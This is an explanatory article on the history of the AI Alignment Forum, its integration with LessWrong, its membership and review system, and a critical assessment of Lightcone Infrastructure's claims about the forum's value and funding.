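# The AI Alignment Forum since 2018: how Lightcone has judged its value, and the dispute over who may post

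## What is the AI Alignment Forum, and how is it tied to LessWrong?

The AI Alignment Forum is a website where researchers discuss AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to pursue what people want. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, trace the term to the fairly narrow task of "pointing an AI in a direction". It now names a whole field, ranging from inferring human values to designing institutions that could govern the technology. Much of the field's writing is never published in journals. For this reason, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, excludes the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, though it describes both as central platforms for the subject "within certain communities".

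LessWrong is the older and much larger of the two sites. It began as a group blog on human rationality, and AI has always been a large part of its discussion. Its present version dates from 2017. According to *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure built both this version and the Alignment Forum. Lightcone still runs both. It was called the LessWrong team until 2021, and for years it was not a separate legal entity. In *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a site for charitable projects, its head Oliver Habryka describes moving the work from its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality, into a new charity. Lightcone's December 2025 fundraising post lists the forum among its many projects, alongside a conference campus in Berkeley and the website for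 AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI.

### From the Agent Foundations Forum to the launch

The Alignment Forum had a predecessor with a narrower scope, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, opened it to the public on 18 March 2015 after several months of private use (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Many of its first users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory. Patrick LaVictoire's *Welcome, new contributors!* (2015) explains that MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join without an introduction.

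The subjects were those of MIRI's research agenda, including decision theory for agents whose choices other agents can predict, reasoning about mathematical facts that nobody has proved or refuted, and corrigibility, the design of systems that do not resist correction by their developers. LaVictoire listed effective altruism, human rationality and "non-technical philosophizing" as off-topic, along with general advances in machine learning unless someone applied them directly to the agenda.

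Three years later, Raymond Arnold gave two reasons for replacing the site in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018). Its design made it awkward to maintain and hard for new researchers to enter. It also focused on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents that MIRI favoured, but people working on other approaches to alignment needed to be in contact with each other too. The LessWrong and Agent Foundations teams had been discussing for several months whether LessWrong's code could support a broader forum. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the announcement of the test version to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October 2018.

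Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that his team had worked with MIRI to import everything from the old forum to the new site and to forward its web addresses so that existing links would keep working.

Habryka's announcement focuses mostly on newcomers. He wrote that one core goal of the design was to make it easier for people to start technical work on alignment. One way to do this was to provide better introductory material, in the form of three "sequences" (ordered series of posts, like the chapters of a short book) that appeared at about one post a day over the following weeks. The first, *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, is about how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it is trying to understand. The other way was to give newcomers an easier route into the discussion through LessWrong.

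The ambition for the forum had grown a little by August 2021, when Lightcone published a revised guide, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). The FAQ describes a "single online hub" for everything from technical models of agency to questions of strategy, and expresses the hope that the forum will serve as the field's archive and library. It recommends four introductory sequences. Readers later complained in the comments that the list was out of date and had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. One of them had found the illustrated *Embedded Agency* a confusing place to start. Those replying on the forum's behalf agreed that the list needed an update.

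The FAQ argues that a well-designed forum now has advantages over journals and conferences, which academic fields usually organise themselves around and which might once have been the best tools. It says such a forum publishes work immediately, lets many readers rate a piece instead of two or three referees, and gives every contribution a link that anyone can share. The founders expected this to produce good standards sooner in a field that had not settled on its basic methods. They also thought that having the material in one accessible place would help new researchers get up to speed.

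The case for the forum's speed has held up better than the case for it as a source of review. *An alignment journal: features and policies* (2026), a plan for a peer-reviewed alignment journal, acknowledges that online posting is extremely fast and that a few pieces attract deep scrutiny. But it argues that less popular work often gets no expert review, and that experts get little credit for forum comments because universities regard them as informal. The journal would pay its reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. Its organisers have an interest in finding a gap to fill, but the weakness they describe follows from how a forum works. Nobody assigns readers to posts, so a difficult piece by an unknown author may get none. The organisers still plan to use the forum, among other places, to announce submissions so that suitable reviewers can volunteer.

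### How the two sites connect

The Alignment Forum and LessWrong run on the same code and database. An account on one works on the other, and the editor, voting buttons and notifications are nearly all shared. The Alignment Forum is therefore closer to a selective view of LessWrong than to a separate site. One commenter on the 2018 test version similarly described it as LessWrong with a filter that admits only a chosen set of people.

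Anything a member posts on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong too, where anyone with an account can reply. LessWrong posts and comments appear on the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes them, and most are never promoted. Promoted items stay on LessWrong, and their authors keep full ownership of them.

Both sites use karma, a running score that readers' votes raise or lower. LessWrong displays a main score that combines the votes from both sites and, beside it, a smaller one for the Alignment Forum alone. The Alignment Forum displays only its own score. Arnold's reason for the split was that the forum's score would more closely reflect what technical researchers think of a contribution, regardless of its popularity with the wider LessWrong readership. A LessWrong user immediately objected that the new symbols and scores made status differences on the site more explicit,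 and asked the team to at least hide them.

Suppose a graduate student who is not a member of the Alignment Forum reads a post on LessWrong about how a system might learn human preferences. A member wrote the post on the Alignment Forum, and the software copied it to LessWrong. The student spots a gap in the argument and writes a comment, which appears publicly on LessWrong within seconds. Other users vote on it and reply, but people reading the post on the Alignment Forum don't see the comment, the votes or the replies.

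A day later, a member sees the comment on LessWrong, finds the objection a good one and promotes it. (In the forum's early years, a comment was also promoted automatically when a member replied to it from the Alignment Forum.) The comment now appears under the post on both sites, but its karma on the Alignment Forum doesn't include votes from LessWrong. The student can answer replies to it there and, under the rules Arnold set out for the test version, can also vote on the forum's content. The student is still not a member, so a later comment on another post would again start on LessWrong. If members often promote the student's work and vote it up, the system Habryka described at the launch recommends the student to the moderators for membership.

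Members of the Alignment Forum can post and comment there without review, and can promote other people's content to it. The second power, which is more unusual, explains much of how Lightcone treats the role. In 2021, replying to a critical post called *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, Habryka wrote that a member is closer to a curator than to an author, and that most people with posts on the Alignment Forum are not members. Under the early rules, members could promote comments themselves but could only suggest posts to a small group of moderators. By 2021 the FAQ let members promote both. It also opened a review queue, so non-members can submit work directly instead of relying on promotion from LessWrong.

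Habryka joined the sites so closely mainly to get enough active participants. He argued in the same reply that people rarely keep checking several websites, and that many of the researchers he most wanted were already reading LessWrong. Earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regulars, and he expected that the Alignment Forum would have failed too without the connection. Nobody can test that directly, but it is consistent with what the first users told Lightcone. In a survey of people invited to the test version, which 34 of them answered, Lightcone asked whether the integration would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant no difference and higher numbers meant more. The median answer was 3 and the mean 3.7, and only one person answered below 3. The survey could not measure the views of researchers who had no interest in joining.

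The link also has drawbacks. Habryka was replying to an academic who had not wanted a review of interpretability research to appear only on LessWrong, because newcomers would think the site was a forum about rationality. The academic also worried that AI safety might inherit the rationalist community's political associations. Habryka called this a valid concern, which his team had discussed at length when setting up the forum, but judged that the benefits of the connection outweighed it. Sharing code and data also greatly reduces the engineering and moderation work for his team, which was already overstretched.

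### Size, content and oversight

The fullest figures for the forum come from its August 2021 FAQ, according to which several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments in the first three years. The forum had between 50 and 100 members, the same range as at launch, and the FAQ said that the group would not grow quickly. Because contributors far outnumbered members, these figures support Habryka's remark that most authors are not members.

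Kirchner and colleagues, outside researchers who collected the field's writing for analysis in 2022, found 2,138 articles on the Alignment Forum and some 28,000 on LessWrong. The forum's articles mostly had a single author or a small team, possibly in part because the feature for naming co-authors was added late. Across the forum and preprints combined, most researchers had written fewer than five pieces, and six had written more than 60. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum, and applied work on machine learning as preprints.

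Despite that tilt towards theory, the first users wanted to see machine-learning research almost as often. In the same survey of 34, they rated how often they wanted various kinds of content, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). New theoretical research scored 4.4, new machine-learning research of the kind that OpenAI's and DeepMind's safety teams produce scored 4.2, and ordinary forecasting of when advanced AI will arrive scored 2.2.

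Later figures mostly describe LessWrong as a whole. Lightcone reports that LessWrong had almost twice as many visitors in 2025 as in previous years, but the two sites share content, so this is weak evidence about the Alignment Forum. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, is better evidence that the forum is still in use, because its compilers went through all Alignment Forum posts and every alignment preprint they could find.

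The FAQ says that an independent board "oversees major decisions concerning the Forum". Representatives of the major alignment research organisations sit on it, together with some independent members. The FAQ does not name them, define a major decision, or explain what happens if the board and Lightcone disagree. This board is separate from Lightcone's own board of directors, which has three members. Habryka has confirmed that he alone decides who sits on Lightcone's board.

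Public evidence of the oversight board's work is hard to find. When Habryka defended the membership rules in 2021, he cited what researchers had told his team, the trust that promotion requires and a shortage of staff, and he said the team invited people in occasional rounds. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator recalls going through a batch of old applications before a writing day for MIRI's summer fellows and approving three or four people. Admitting a few members may well not count as a major decision, and a board can also work in private. The visible outside influence came through individuals. The early list of people who could move posts onto the forum included Garrabrant and Demski of MIRI and Rohin Shah, later of DeepMind, as well as Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace.

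## What does Lightcone say the forum has achieved?

Lightcone published its fullest account of the forum's achievements in November 2024, six years after the launch, in a post that asked readers for about $3 million. Its earlier statements were shorter and dealt mostly with the forum's purpose. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* contains only one claim about results, and it is about LessWrong. Arnold wrote that open discussion of alignment there had already "allowed newcomers to get up to speed and involved".

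### Yearly reviews and the doubts of 2023

In late 2019 the team began asking users to review old posts. *LW Team Updates* (2019) describes the first round, in which users nominated posts from 2018, reviewed them during December and then voted on the best. Habryka writes in an appeal on Manifund that the review has taken place every year since and picks out the best work from both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The votes are a fair guide to which posts the sites' users still value a year later, but they don't show whether those posts would have existed without the forum.

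Habryka reports in *Review AI Alignment posts* that people had often told him the field needed more of a review process, among them Shah and staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. He was reluctant to set up an official one because researchers had not agreed on the basics of the subject, which made shared standards of quality hard to write, and because he could not promise the time to maintain it. A commenter on *Reviewing the Review* opposed any review that reached beyond the forum, because alignment researchers outside its community had "very different ideas about how progress is made" and had never endorsed its standards. For the same reason, praise from the forum's users is weak evidence of its value to the whole field.

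The team's own doubts became public in April 2023, in a discussion about moderation on LessWrong. Users were debating whether newcomers should have read the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. One user pointed out that because Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, even a researcher publishing a technical post on the inner workings of a neural network might have to read them first.

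A member of the team replied that the forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion. When it opened, nearly everyone in the field had read the Sequences, and the aim was just to have some public place for discussion. The field had since grown so much that the team member somewhat wished alignment researchers had another forum to go to, which would leave the team freer to shape LessWrong's culture and shared assumptions. The team member expected changes within months. The team might rename the forum, start a broader and more independent one, or shut the forum down and let other people fill the gap.

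This account of the forum's purpose is hard to reconcile with what the team had published. In 2018 Habryka announced "a new hub for technical AI alignment research and discussion", and in 2021 the team wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* that it hoped to run "the foremost discussion platform and publication destination" for the subject. The 2021 ambition came close to hosting every conversation about alignment, which a hub need not do. Habryka had also credited the link with LessWrong for the forum's survival, but two years later that link was interfering with what the team wanted LessWrong to be.

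Lightcone did not close or rename the forum. Its funding appeal of mid-2023, a couple of months after the exchange, listed the forum right after LessWrong among its projects but made no separate case for it. Habryka wrote only that Lightcone's projects had a decent chance of reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and that this was hard to know. In August 2026 the forum's information page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, was still online under the same name and showed the FAQ from 2021.

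Habryka's Manifund appeal, written when the Berkeley campus had been open for less than a year, was much bolder. He claimed that the vast majority of public thinking about existential risk from AI, especially before 2022, had taken place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He also thought the two sites had greatly influenced the strategy of "basically everyone" then working on the problem, mostly for the better. He gave no count to support either claim. His evidence was a selection of well-regarded posts with praise from researchers. Much of this evidence reappeared in the November 2024 fundraiser.

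### Learning the field from public text

That fundraiser, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, contains Lightcone's most specific claim about the forum. Habryka wrote that in 2017 it was "basically not possible (or took 200+ hrs)" to understand and contribute to alignment from public writing. People learned the subject by talking to a few core researchers, mainly at MIRI and around Paul Christiano, who later headed the Alignment Research Center. The forum was meant to let anyone learn the field's core ideas by reading explanations and discussions online. He judged that Lightcone had largely achieved this, because by 2020 many people could viably learn the subject by spending 20 to 30 hours with the best content on LessWrong.

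Taken literally, the two figures mean that learning the field became seven to ten times faster in three years. Habryka does not explain how he got them, and they may not measure the same thing. The first covers understanding and contributing to the field, while the second covers a "viable route", which could mean much less. His starting point is also doubtful. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time study, which is a serious obstacle but far from impossible, and Arnold's remark about newcomers on LessWrong dates from before the forum's official launch.

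Habryka supports the claim with a rating by Rohin Shah, who wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". In the fundraiser, Habryka presents this as agreement, but he quotes only that clause, without the surrounding discussion or any description of what would earn a 10. Shah clearly thought the forum had made a large difference, since the score implies that there was almost nothing useful before it. But a field whose materials deserve 3 out of 10 has not "largely achieved" much in teaching, so the rating is better evidence that the forum helped than that it helped as much as Habryka claims. Shah was also partly judging his own work, since he wrote *Value Learning*, one of the four introductory sequences that the FAQ recommends.

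The rest of the evidence is a list of 14 posts, most of them with comments from researchers who found them useful. Eight appeared after 2020, so they aren't evidence of what a newcomer could have read by then. The earlier ones fit the claim better. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, said that Alex Zhu's 2018 guide to Christiano's research agenda was the first thing that made him feel he understood the whole agenda, and a major reason he came to work on it. Shah said of *Embedded Agency* that he now had "some understanding" of MIRI's work on agent foundations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, used Hubinger's 2020 overview of 11 proposals for building safe AI to bring other people up to date.

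These comments are good evidence that the field had been obscure even to people inside it, and that some posts on the forum helped. Hubinger's is especially useful because he explains how one post led to his choice of work. But the comments come from people who already were, or soon became, researchers. A beginner with 30 hours to spend has a different problem, which is finding the right posts.

The makers of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course that grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, recall that there was no great way to learn about alignment before 2020. In that year, beginners were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum and talk to researchers. The course's makers criticised the forum as an unstructured list of posts where amateurs could not tell the seminal pieces from the half-baked ones and every reader had to build a picture of the field from scratch.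 They said conversations took up a lot of researchers' time and favoured confident people who did not mind asking basic questions.

Their account supports part of Lightcone's claim. By 2020 the forum was the obvious place to send someone, which suggests that the written material existed. Some researchers told the course's makers that a course was unnecessary because serious people could already learn from the sources. The makers conceded that anyone willing to work through those sources alone might well become a successful researcher.

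However, the two accounts conflict on how easy the route was. Lightcone's figure assumes that the reader spends the 20 to 30 hours on the best content, but nobody had yet selected that content for beginners. Personal conversation, which the forum was supposed to make less necessary, was still half of the standard advice. The course took five hours a week for eight weeks, or 40 hours, even with a curriculum that Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, had helped to choose. Its second round drew 230 applicants from around the world, so many people evidently wanted more help than the forum gave. Both accounts are self-interested, since Lightcone says it closed a gap and the course's makers went on to fill the one they describe. Still, the forum and the course were more partners than rivals, because a curriculum needs texts, and Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* is another of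 the four sequences that the FAQ recommends.

Later comments on that reading list support the same conclusion. One reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 wrote under *Welcome & FAQ!* that it was the first place they had found with clear advice, and that they had followed it quite literally. The forum was built for newcomers like this, and the page did bring them in. But for some time they did not know of anything important beyond the four sequences on the list, and they suggested adding a link to the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. Another reader noted that even Christiano's work had moved far beyond his sequence on the list.

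The team had agreed to an update, and one person replied offering to paste in a new paragraph, with light edits, if someone would write it. In August 2026, the information page still displayed a request that it link to another guide. Lightcone built a place where researchers explained their ideas in public, but beginners who needed those explanations organized and kept current got better help elsewhere.

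### Research that might not have appeared

Lightcone also claims that without the forum, the vast majority of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong would have stayed unpublished, and that the research would have been worse. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka argues that an intelligent and philosophically mature audience leads people to write things they otherwise wouldn't. He says that most of this research appears nowhere else.

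His main example is Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, an influential essay on how AI could lead to disaster. Christiano had a blog about alignment but published the essay only on the Alignment Forum. That a leading researcher preferred the forum is some evidence of its value, but it doesn't show that the essay depended on the forum. Without the forum, Christiano could have posted the essay on his blog, and might well have done so. The general argument has the same weakness, since work that appears in only one place may have had other outlets.

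Hubinger and his co-authors wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, another post on Lightcone's list, as both a sequence and a paper, so it is an exception to the rule that this research appears nowhere else. Habryka's claim is more plausible for theory, strategy and informal explanation than for experiments, which researchers could already publish as preprints.

He also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him feel better about polishing and posting several dialogues, some of them previously private. Bensinger said it had also made public discussion of AI safety "more open, candid, and unpolished", so MIRI could release similar material with less worry about harming the wider debate. Of the people Lightcone cites, he comes closest to saying that certain texts would otherwise have stayed unpublished. But he credits LessWrong and does not mention the Alignment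 Forum. One of his two examples, a dialogue comparing alignment to rocketry, was already on another website, Arbital.

Zhu's guide to Christiano's agenda is a stronger example. Habryka grants that Zhu might have spent just as long studying Christiano's ideas without the forum, but then Yudkowsky could not have read the result, and other researchers would have seen neither Zhu's explanation nor Yudkowsky's response. The benefit came from the exchange that followed publication, and a personal blog with few readers would have been a poor substitute. This single case is the only support Habryka gives for the claim that the forum improved research. Nobody has compared the quality of forum posts with similar work published elsewhere.

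### Evidence about LessWrong, claims about the forum

Much of the remaining evidence is about LessWrong as a whole. The November 2024 post credits Lightcone's version of LessWrong with about 30,000 additional posts, 100,000 additional comments and 20 million additional visitors. The activity graphs on Manifund include the Alignment Forum but don't show it separately. Habryka calls such statistics a "sign of life" that falls far short of proving a large benefit. Even the accessibility claim begins with the goal of the Alignment Forum but ends with the best content on LessWrong.

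Habryka's claims about influence also don't separate the effect of the Alignment Forum from that of the much larger LessWrong. He says that ideas from LessWrong have clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He quotes Matt Clifford, who chairs the British research agency ARIA, on a visit to China before an AI summit. Clifford was struck that people there wanted to discuss much the same list of risks as one would find in a post on LessWrong or the EA Forum, though he did not know how much of the resemblance was causal. Habryka also cites Lina Khan, who answered a question about her "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, when she was head of the US Federal Trade Commission. He traces the term to LessWrong comments.

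The forum's counterfactual value is the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without it. Alignment researchers were already writing on LessWrong, so many of the forum's posts would probably have appeared there anyway. The forum added a separate audience of specialists, a filter and a venue that some researchers may have found more respectable. A useful test would be to pick posts at random, including obscure ones, and ask each author where else they would have published the piece and whether they would have written it at all. One could also compare promoted posts with similar ones that nobody promoted, to see whether promotion brought expert replies or later citations.

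Testing the accessibility claim would require different data, such as reports from researchers who entered the field in different years on what they read, how long it took and who helped them. The forum would still not account for all of the improvement after 2017, because the field was growing and more researchers would have produced more explanations on any platform.

In the same fundraiser, Habryka writes that Lightcone is responsible for a substantial fraction of the positive effects of AI safety as a field. He also writes that the wider community around it has had negative effects, which he expects to be of comparable size, so it is unclear whether the overall effect is good or bad. He believes Lightcone has reduced the harm. But if he is right that the good and bad effects are of similar size, evidence that a post drew people into the field or changed their minds is not enough to show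 that it did good.

### The appeal of December 2025

In the December 2025 fundraiser, Habryka reprinted the 2024 passages on influence and accessibility, including the 200 hours and Shah's rating, and added that he largely stood by them. On intellectual progress, he acknowledged that the year had brought little new evidence of a different kind. He thought readers who were not convinced by the previous decade of ideas were unlikely to change their minds now.

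His new examples again concern LessWrong or other projects. He mentions the debates AI 2027 set off about when advanced AI will arrive, and says that views developed on LessWrong had substantially influenced discussion of AI laws in California and the European Union. For some projects he estimates Lightcone's share of the credit, about 30% for AI 2027 and about 7% for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book on AI risk from MIRI. The passage on the Alignment Forum contains no such estimate. By June 2026 the appeal's donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, had raised $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. Its opening lines name LessWrong and the Berkeley campus but not the forum, which is included only implicitly in "many other pieces of infrastructure".

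## How well do surveys, funders and critics support the case?

The best outside evidence on Lightcone's value comes from Open Philanthropy, which twice surveyed people working on AI safety and related problems about what had helped them. Open Philanthropy had funded Lightcone, but it ran the surveys to find out where its money did the most good, and it had no obvious reason to overstate LessWrong's value.

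### Two surveys of people already in the field

Open Philanthropy's staff chose whom to invite, looking for people who seemed to be doing the most promising work on reducing global catastrophic risks and whose careers might recently have been influenced by something important. About 200 people responded in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. In both surveys, staff asked respondents which organisations, individuals and programmes had been particularly important in getting them involved or had made them more effective.

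For 2020, the staff gave more weight to respondents whose work they expected to matter more. They then divided each organisation's costs by its weighted score to get a price in dollars per "net weighted impact point". An organisation that spent $1 million and earned 10,000 points would have a price of $100 per point. The points have no meaning outside the survey, so only the ratios between organisations' prices are informative.

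*(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* reprints the results for five organisations. SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run summer programme for mathematically talented teenagers, was the cheapest at $9 a point. LessWrong 2.0, Lightcone's version of the site, came second at $46, just over half the $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum together cost $223 a point, and the Center for Applied Rationality cost $273.

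SPARC's figure doesn't include the value of its volunteers' time, so LessWrong may have been closer to first place than it looks. But ranking second of five doesn't make LessWrong second in the field, because Open Philanthropy chose which organisations to include partly by how easily it could get their budgets. Habryka also left out one organisation that had ranked below LessWrong, at that organisation's request.

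Open Philanthropy gave Lightcone counts from the 2023 survey, but no cost-effectiveness estimates. The counts came from a section that asked about many items by name and then asked each respondent for their four most important influences. Rounded to the nearest five, 80,000 Hours had 125 mentions, university groups 90, the EA Global conferences 70 and Open Philanthropy 60. Yudkowsky's writing had 45, the rest of LessWrong 40, and Lightcone's other work 15. So about one respondent in nine put LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky's writing, in their top four.

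Neither set of results lists the Alignment Forum. Habryka's excerpt from the 2023 list omits the items between LessWrong, with 40 mentions, and Lightcone, with 15, so there may be a separate count for the forum that he did not publish. It would be hard to interpret, because a researcher who read a forum post on LessWrong might well have named LessWrong instead.

### Mentions per million dollars

To compare cost-effectiveness, Habryka divided the 2023 counts by each project's spending from 2020 to early 2023, which he warned was "definitely an abuse of numbers". He left out Open Philanthropy, whose score he thought was an artefact of the survey, and Yudkowsky, whose budget he could not estimate. For Lightcone, he added the 40 mentions of LessWrong to the 15 for its other work. He put Lightcone's average spending at about $2.3 million a year, excluding the construction of Lighthaven, its campus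 in Berkeley.

He does not say exactly how long a period he used, but his figures for 80,000 Hours and EA Global both imply about 3.25 years. For 80,000 Hours, 125 mentions at $6 million a year over 3.25 years comes to 6.4 mentions per million dollars, which matches his figure. The same calculation for Lightcone, with 55 mentions at $2.3 million a year, gives 7.4, but his table has 6.8.

| Project | Mentions | Stated yearly budget | Habryka's mentions per $1M | Recalculated over 3.25 years |
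|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| EA Global conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Rounding may explain the gap, since a Lightcone budget of $2.5 million a year would give 6.8. The gap makes Lightcone look slightly worse than its stated inputs imply, but it doesn't change the order of the four projects.

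Even so, Lightcone ranks ahead of 80,000 Hours only if it spent less than about $2.64 million a year, 15% more than Habryka's figure. He also writes that Lightcone's spending fell from $8 million a year to $3 million, so his figure depends heavily on how much of the earlier spending he assigned to the campus. Excluding the campus was reasonable, because it opened too late to have influenced many respondents, but a modest error in the split would put 80,000 Hours first.

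The choice of mentions affects the score even more. Counting only LessWrong's 40 mentions against the whole budget lowers Lightcone's score to 5.4, just below university groups. That is too harsh, because some of the budget paid for other work. If LessWrong took 65% of the spending, the share of general staff time Habryka expected it to take in 2025, its score rises to 8.2. If Lightcone also deserves half the credit for Yudkowsky's 45 mentions, because it keeps his essays online and attracts readers to them, the score for all its work is 10.4.

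Habryka concluded that Lightcone is competitive with the best projects "by this very narrow methodology", and that the case for its being the very best is unstable. The table supports this conclusion. It can't show whether Lightcone's position changed after 2020, when LessWrong led 80,000 Hours by almost two to one, because the earlier figures weighted respondents by their expected impact and the later ones only count mentions.

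His other measures are weaker still. LessWrong's 20 million yearly page views would earn about $40,000 from advertising at $2 per thousand views, while buying the same number of visits at $2 a click would cost $40 million. These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither measures whether readers learned anything. In Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 fundraiser, Habryka suggested multiplying the previous year's estimates for LessWrong by about 1.5 because traffic and activity had grown. He also acknowledged that AI agents had made visitor statistics much less reliable.

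### A grantmaker's assessment

Eli Rose, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of EA Forum posts about the 2020 survey and had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone. His team tries to find out which projects have increased the number and knowledge of people working on AI safety. In a comment on Lightcone's 2024 appeal, he gave his own view that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive for these goals historically" and would probably remain so at least into the medium term.

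Rose's endorsement is the most useful one the forum has, because he names the forum explicitly, had seen the survey data and was paid to compare such projects. He also said that he felt no debt to LessWrong, had felt less in tune with its culture than some other commenters, and could not recall much contact with it when he was learning about AI safety. He thought common sense supported the surveys too, because the two sites were the main public place online for detailed discussion of safety research agendas, and he increasingly saw mainstream news articles link to them.

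However, his judgement is about specific goals. A site can bring people and knowledge into AI safety without making the world safer, and Habryka is unsure whether the wider community's overall effect has been good. Rose acknowledged that the surveys did not really account for harm. They included questions about negative effects, but the people invited were mostly those the field had helped, and he had other reasons to doubt that the method would capture harm well. Someone who found the forum hostile and left for another career would probably never have been invited.

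One person who had just given Lightcone $10,000 saw a real possibility that LessWrong's prominence had done more harm than good. The donor thought politicians' response to AI risk might depend on whether they associate the idea with "esteemed professors" or "nerdy weirdos". A survey of researchers would not detect this kind of harm. The donor still regarded Lightcone as one of the best places to give.

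Rose also thought people could disagree about what would have replaced the sites. A reader could accept that important discussions happened there and still think they would have gone better elsewhere. Another commenter on the fundraisers, who argued this, was not at all confident that LessWrong was better than ordinary blogs and newsletters, and thought it had probably drawn writing away from them. The commenter also believed its weighted votes encouraged groupthink. On this view, even a large increase in posts could be bad for the community.

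The quality of the replies on the Alignment Forum is the best answer to this objection. A researcher who has worked on alignment full-time since 2021 commented on the December 2025 appeal that they "wouldn't have made a fraction as much progress" without LessWrong and the forum. They valued both the publishing platform and a community designed for careful conversation, and were giving Lightcone their entire budget for reducing existential risk. They could have published the same research on a personal blog, but would have had to find readers themselves. However, this is one grateful user's estimate of how they would have done without the two sites.

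Rose's last major caveat matters most to donors. The forum's past value, even if large, is a poor guide to its marginal value, the good that one more dollar would do. Users write most of the content on a discussion site, and many would keep writing if the staff did less. Rose therefore found it plausible that returns to extra money fall very quickly. He guessed that they fall more steeply than for many other grantees, "perhaps by something like 3x-10x", and called this a very made-up number. Even a much smaller discount would erase Lightcone's narrow lead in Habryka's table.

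Some of Rose's other points favoured giving. Lightcone had little spare capacity, its staff had taken large pay cuts, and he thought good interface design could really improve discussion. But he was sceptical of some of the projects Habryka wanted to start with more money. One researcher made a similar distinction, calling LessWrong's existing value immense but the value of paying for more features "possibly negative". The researcher became more optimistic about further development after getting more details from Habryka and comparing older versions of the site.

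Rose thought that readers who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably see it as one of their best options. A year later, Habryka made a stronger claim. He wrote that the responsible staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) thought Lightcone likely continued to be "highly cost-effective", but that political and reputational concerns prevented them from recommending grants. Rose agreed that the funding had ended because of an outside decision by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, to leave the whole area. But he said that his team had never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone or how much to give, and that he did not know what it would have concluded.

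The remaining funders are closer to Lightcone. Lightcone helped build the grant allocation system used by its largest institutional supporter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About half of the fund's evaluators have had to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone because they are friends with the team. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who ranked Lightcone first among the charities he reviewed, wrote that losing just the Alignment Forum would be a major mistake. He disclosed that he sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality, Lightcone's former parent, and has long known everyone involved.

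### What Lightcone spends, and on what

Lightcone used about $3.1 million in donations in 2025. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and earned $3.2 million, so donations covered the remaining $400,000 or so. Another $1.7 million went to LessWrong and the other projects, and the last $1 million to a mortgage payment deferred from 2024. Without that one-off payment, Habryka expected to need about $2 million to continue as before in 2026, and he hoped to raise $3 million.

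He wrote that Lightcone would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. In that case he would start selling the campus and make sure LessWrong's content ended up somewhere suitable, but he did not expect to run the site for long on a much smaller budget. Lightcone was somewhat less firm about the threshold in the comments. Asked about the fundraising targets, it replied that $1.4 million was not "a particularly natural milestone" and that reaching it would still mean major cuts.

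Lightcone Infrastructure raised roughly $1.46 million through its donation page, just above the threshold. The total could be higher, because Lightcone invited donors to arrange large gifts directly. Lightcone has also remained active, and now runs Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps donors choose projects and share the cost. The platform has completed its first round of grants. Its website introduces Lightcone as the organisation behind LessWrong and Lighthaven, without mentioning the Alignment Forum in that description.

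Lightcone has also published no separate cost for the forum. The closest figure is for LessWrong, which costs over $1 million a year according to the 2024 appeal. Most of this is probably staff pay. Lightcone's projected budget at the time included about $1.4 million in salaries for six people, and 65% of that is $910,000.

How much of this to attribute to the forum depends on which site closes. If Lightcone closed the forum and kept LessWrong, it would probably save little, because the two share nearly all their software and content. The forum could therefore be excellent value even if its benefits were modest. But if LessWrong closed, somebody would have to pay for the software, moderation and archive that the forum now gets almost for free. A donor can't fund the forum without supporting LessWrong, so a low cost estimate for the forum alone would be misleading too.

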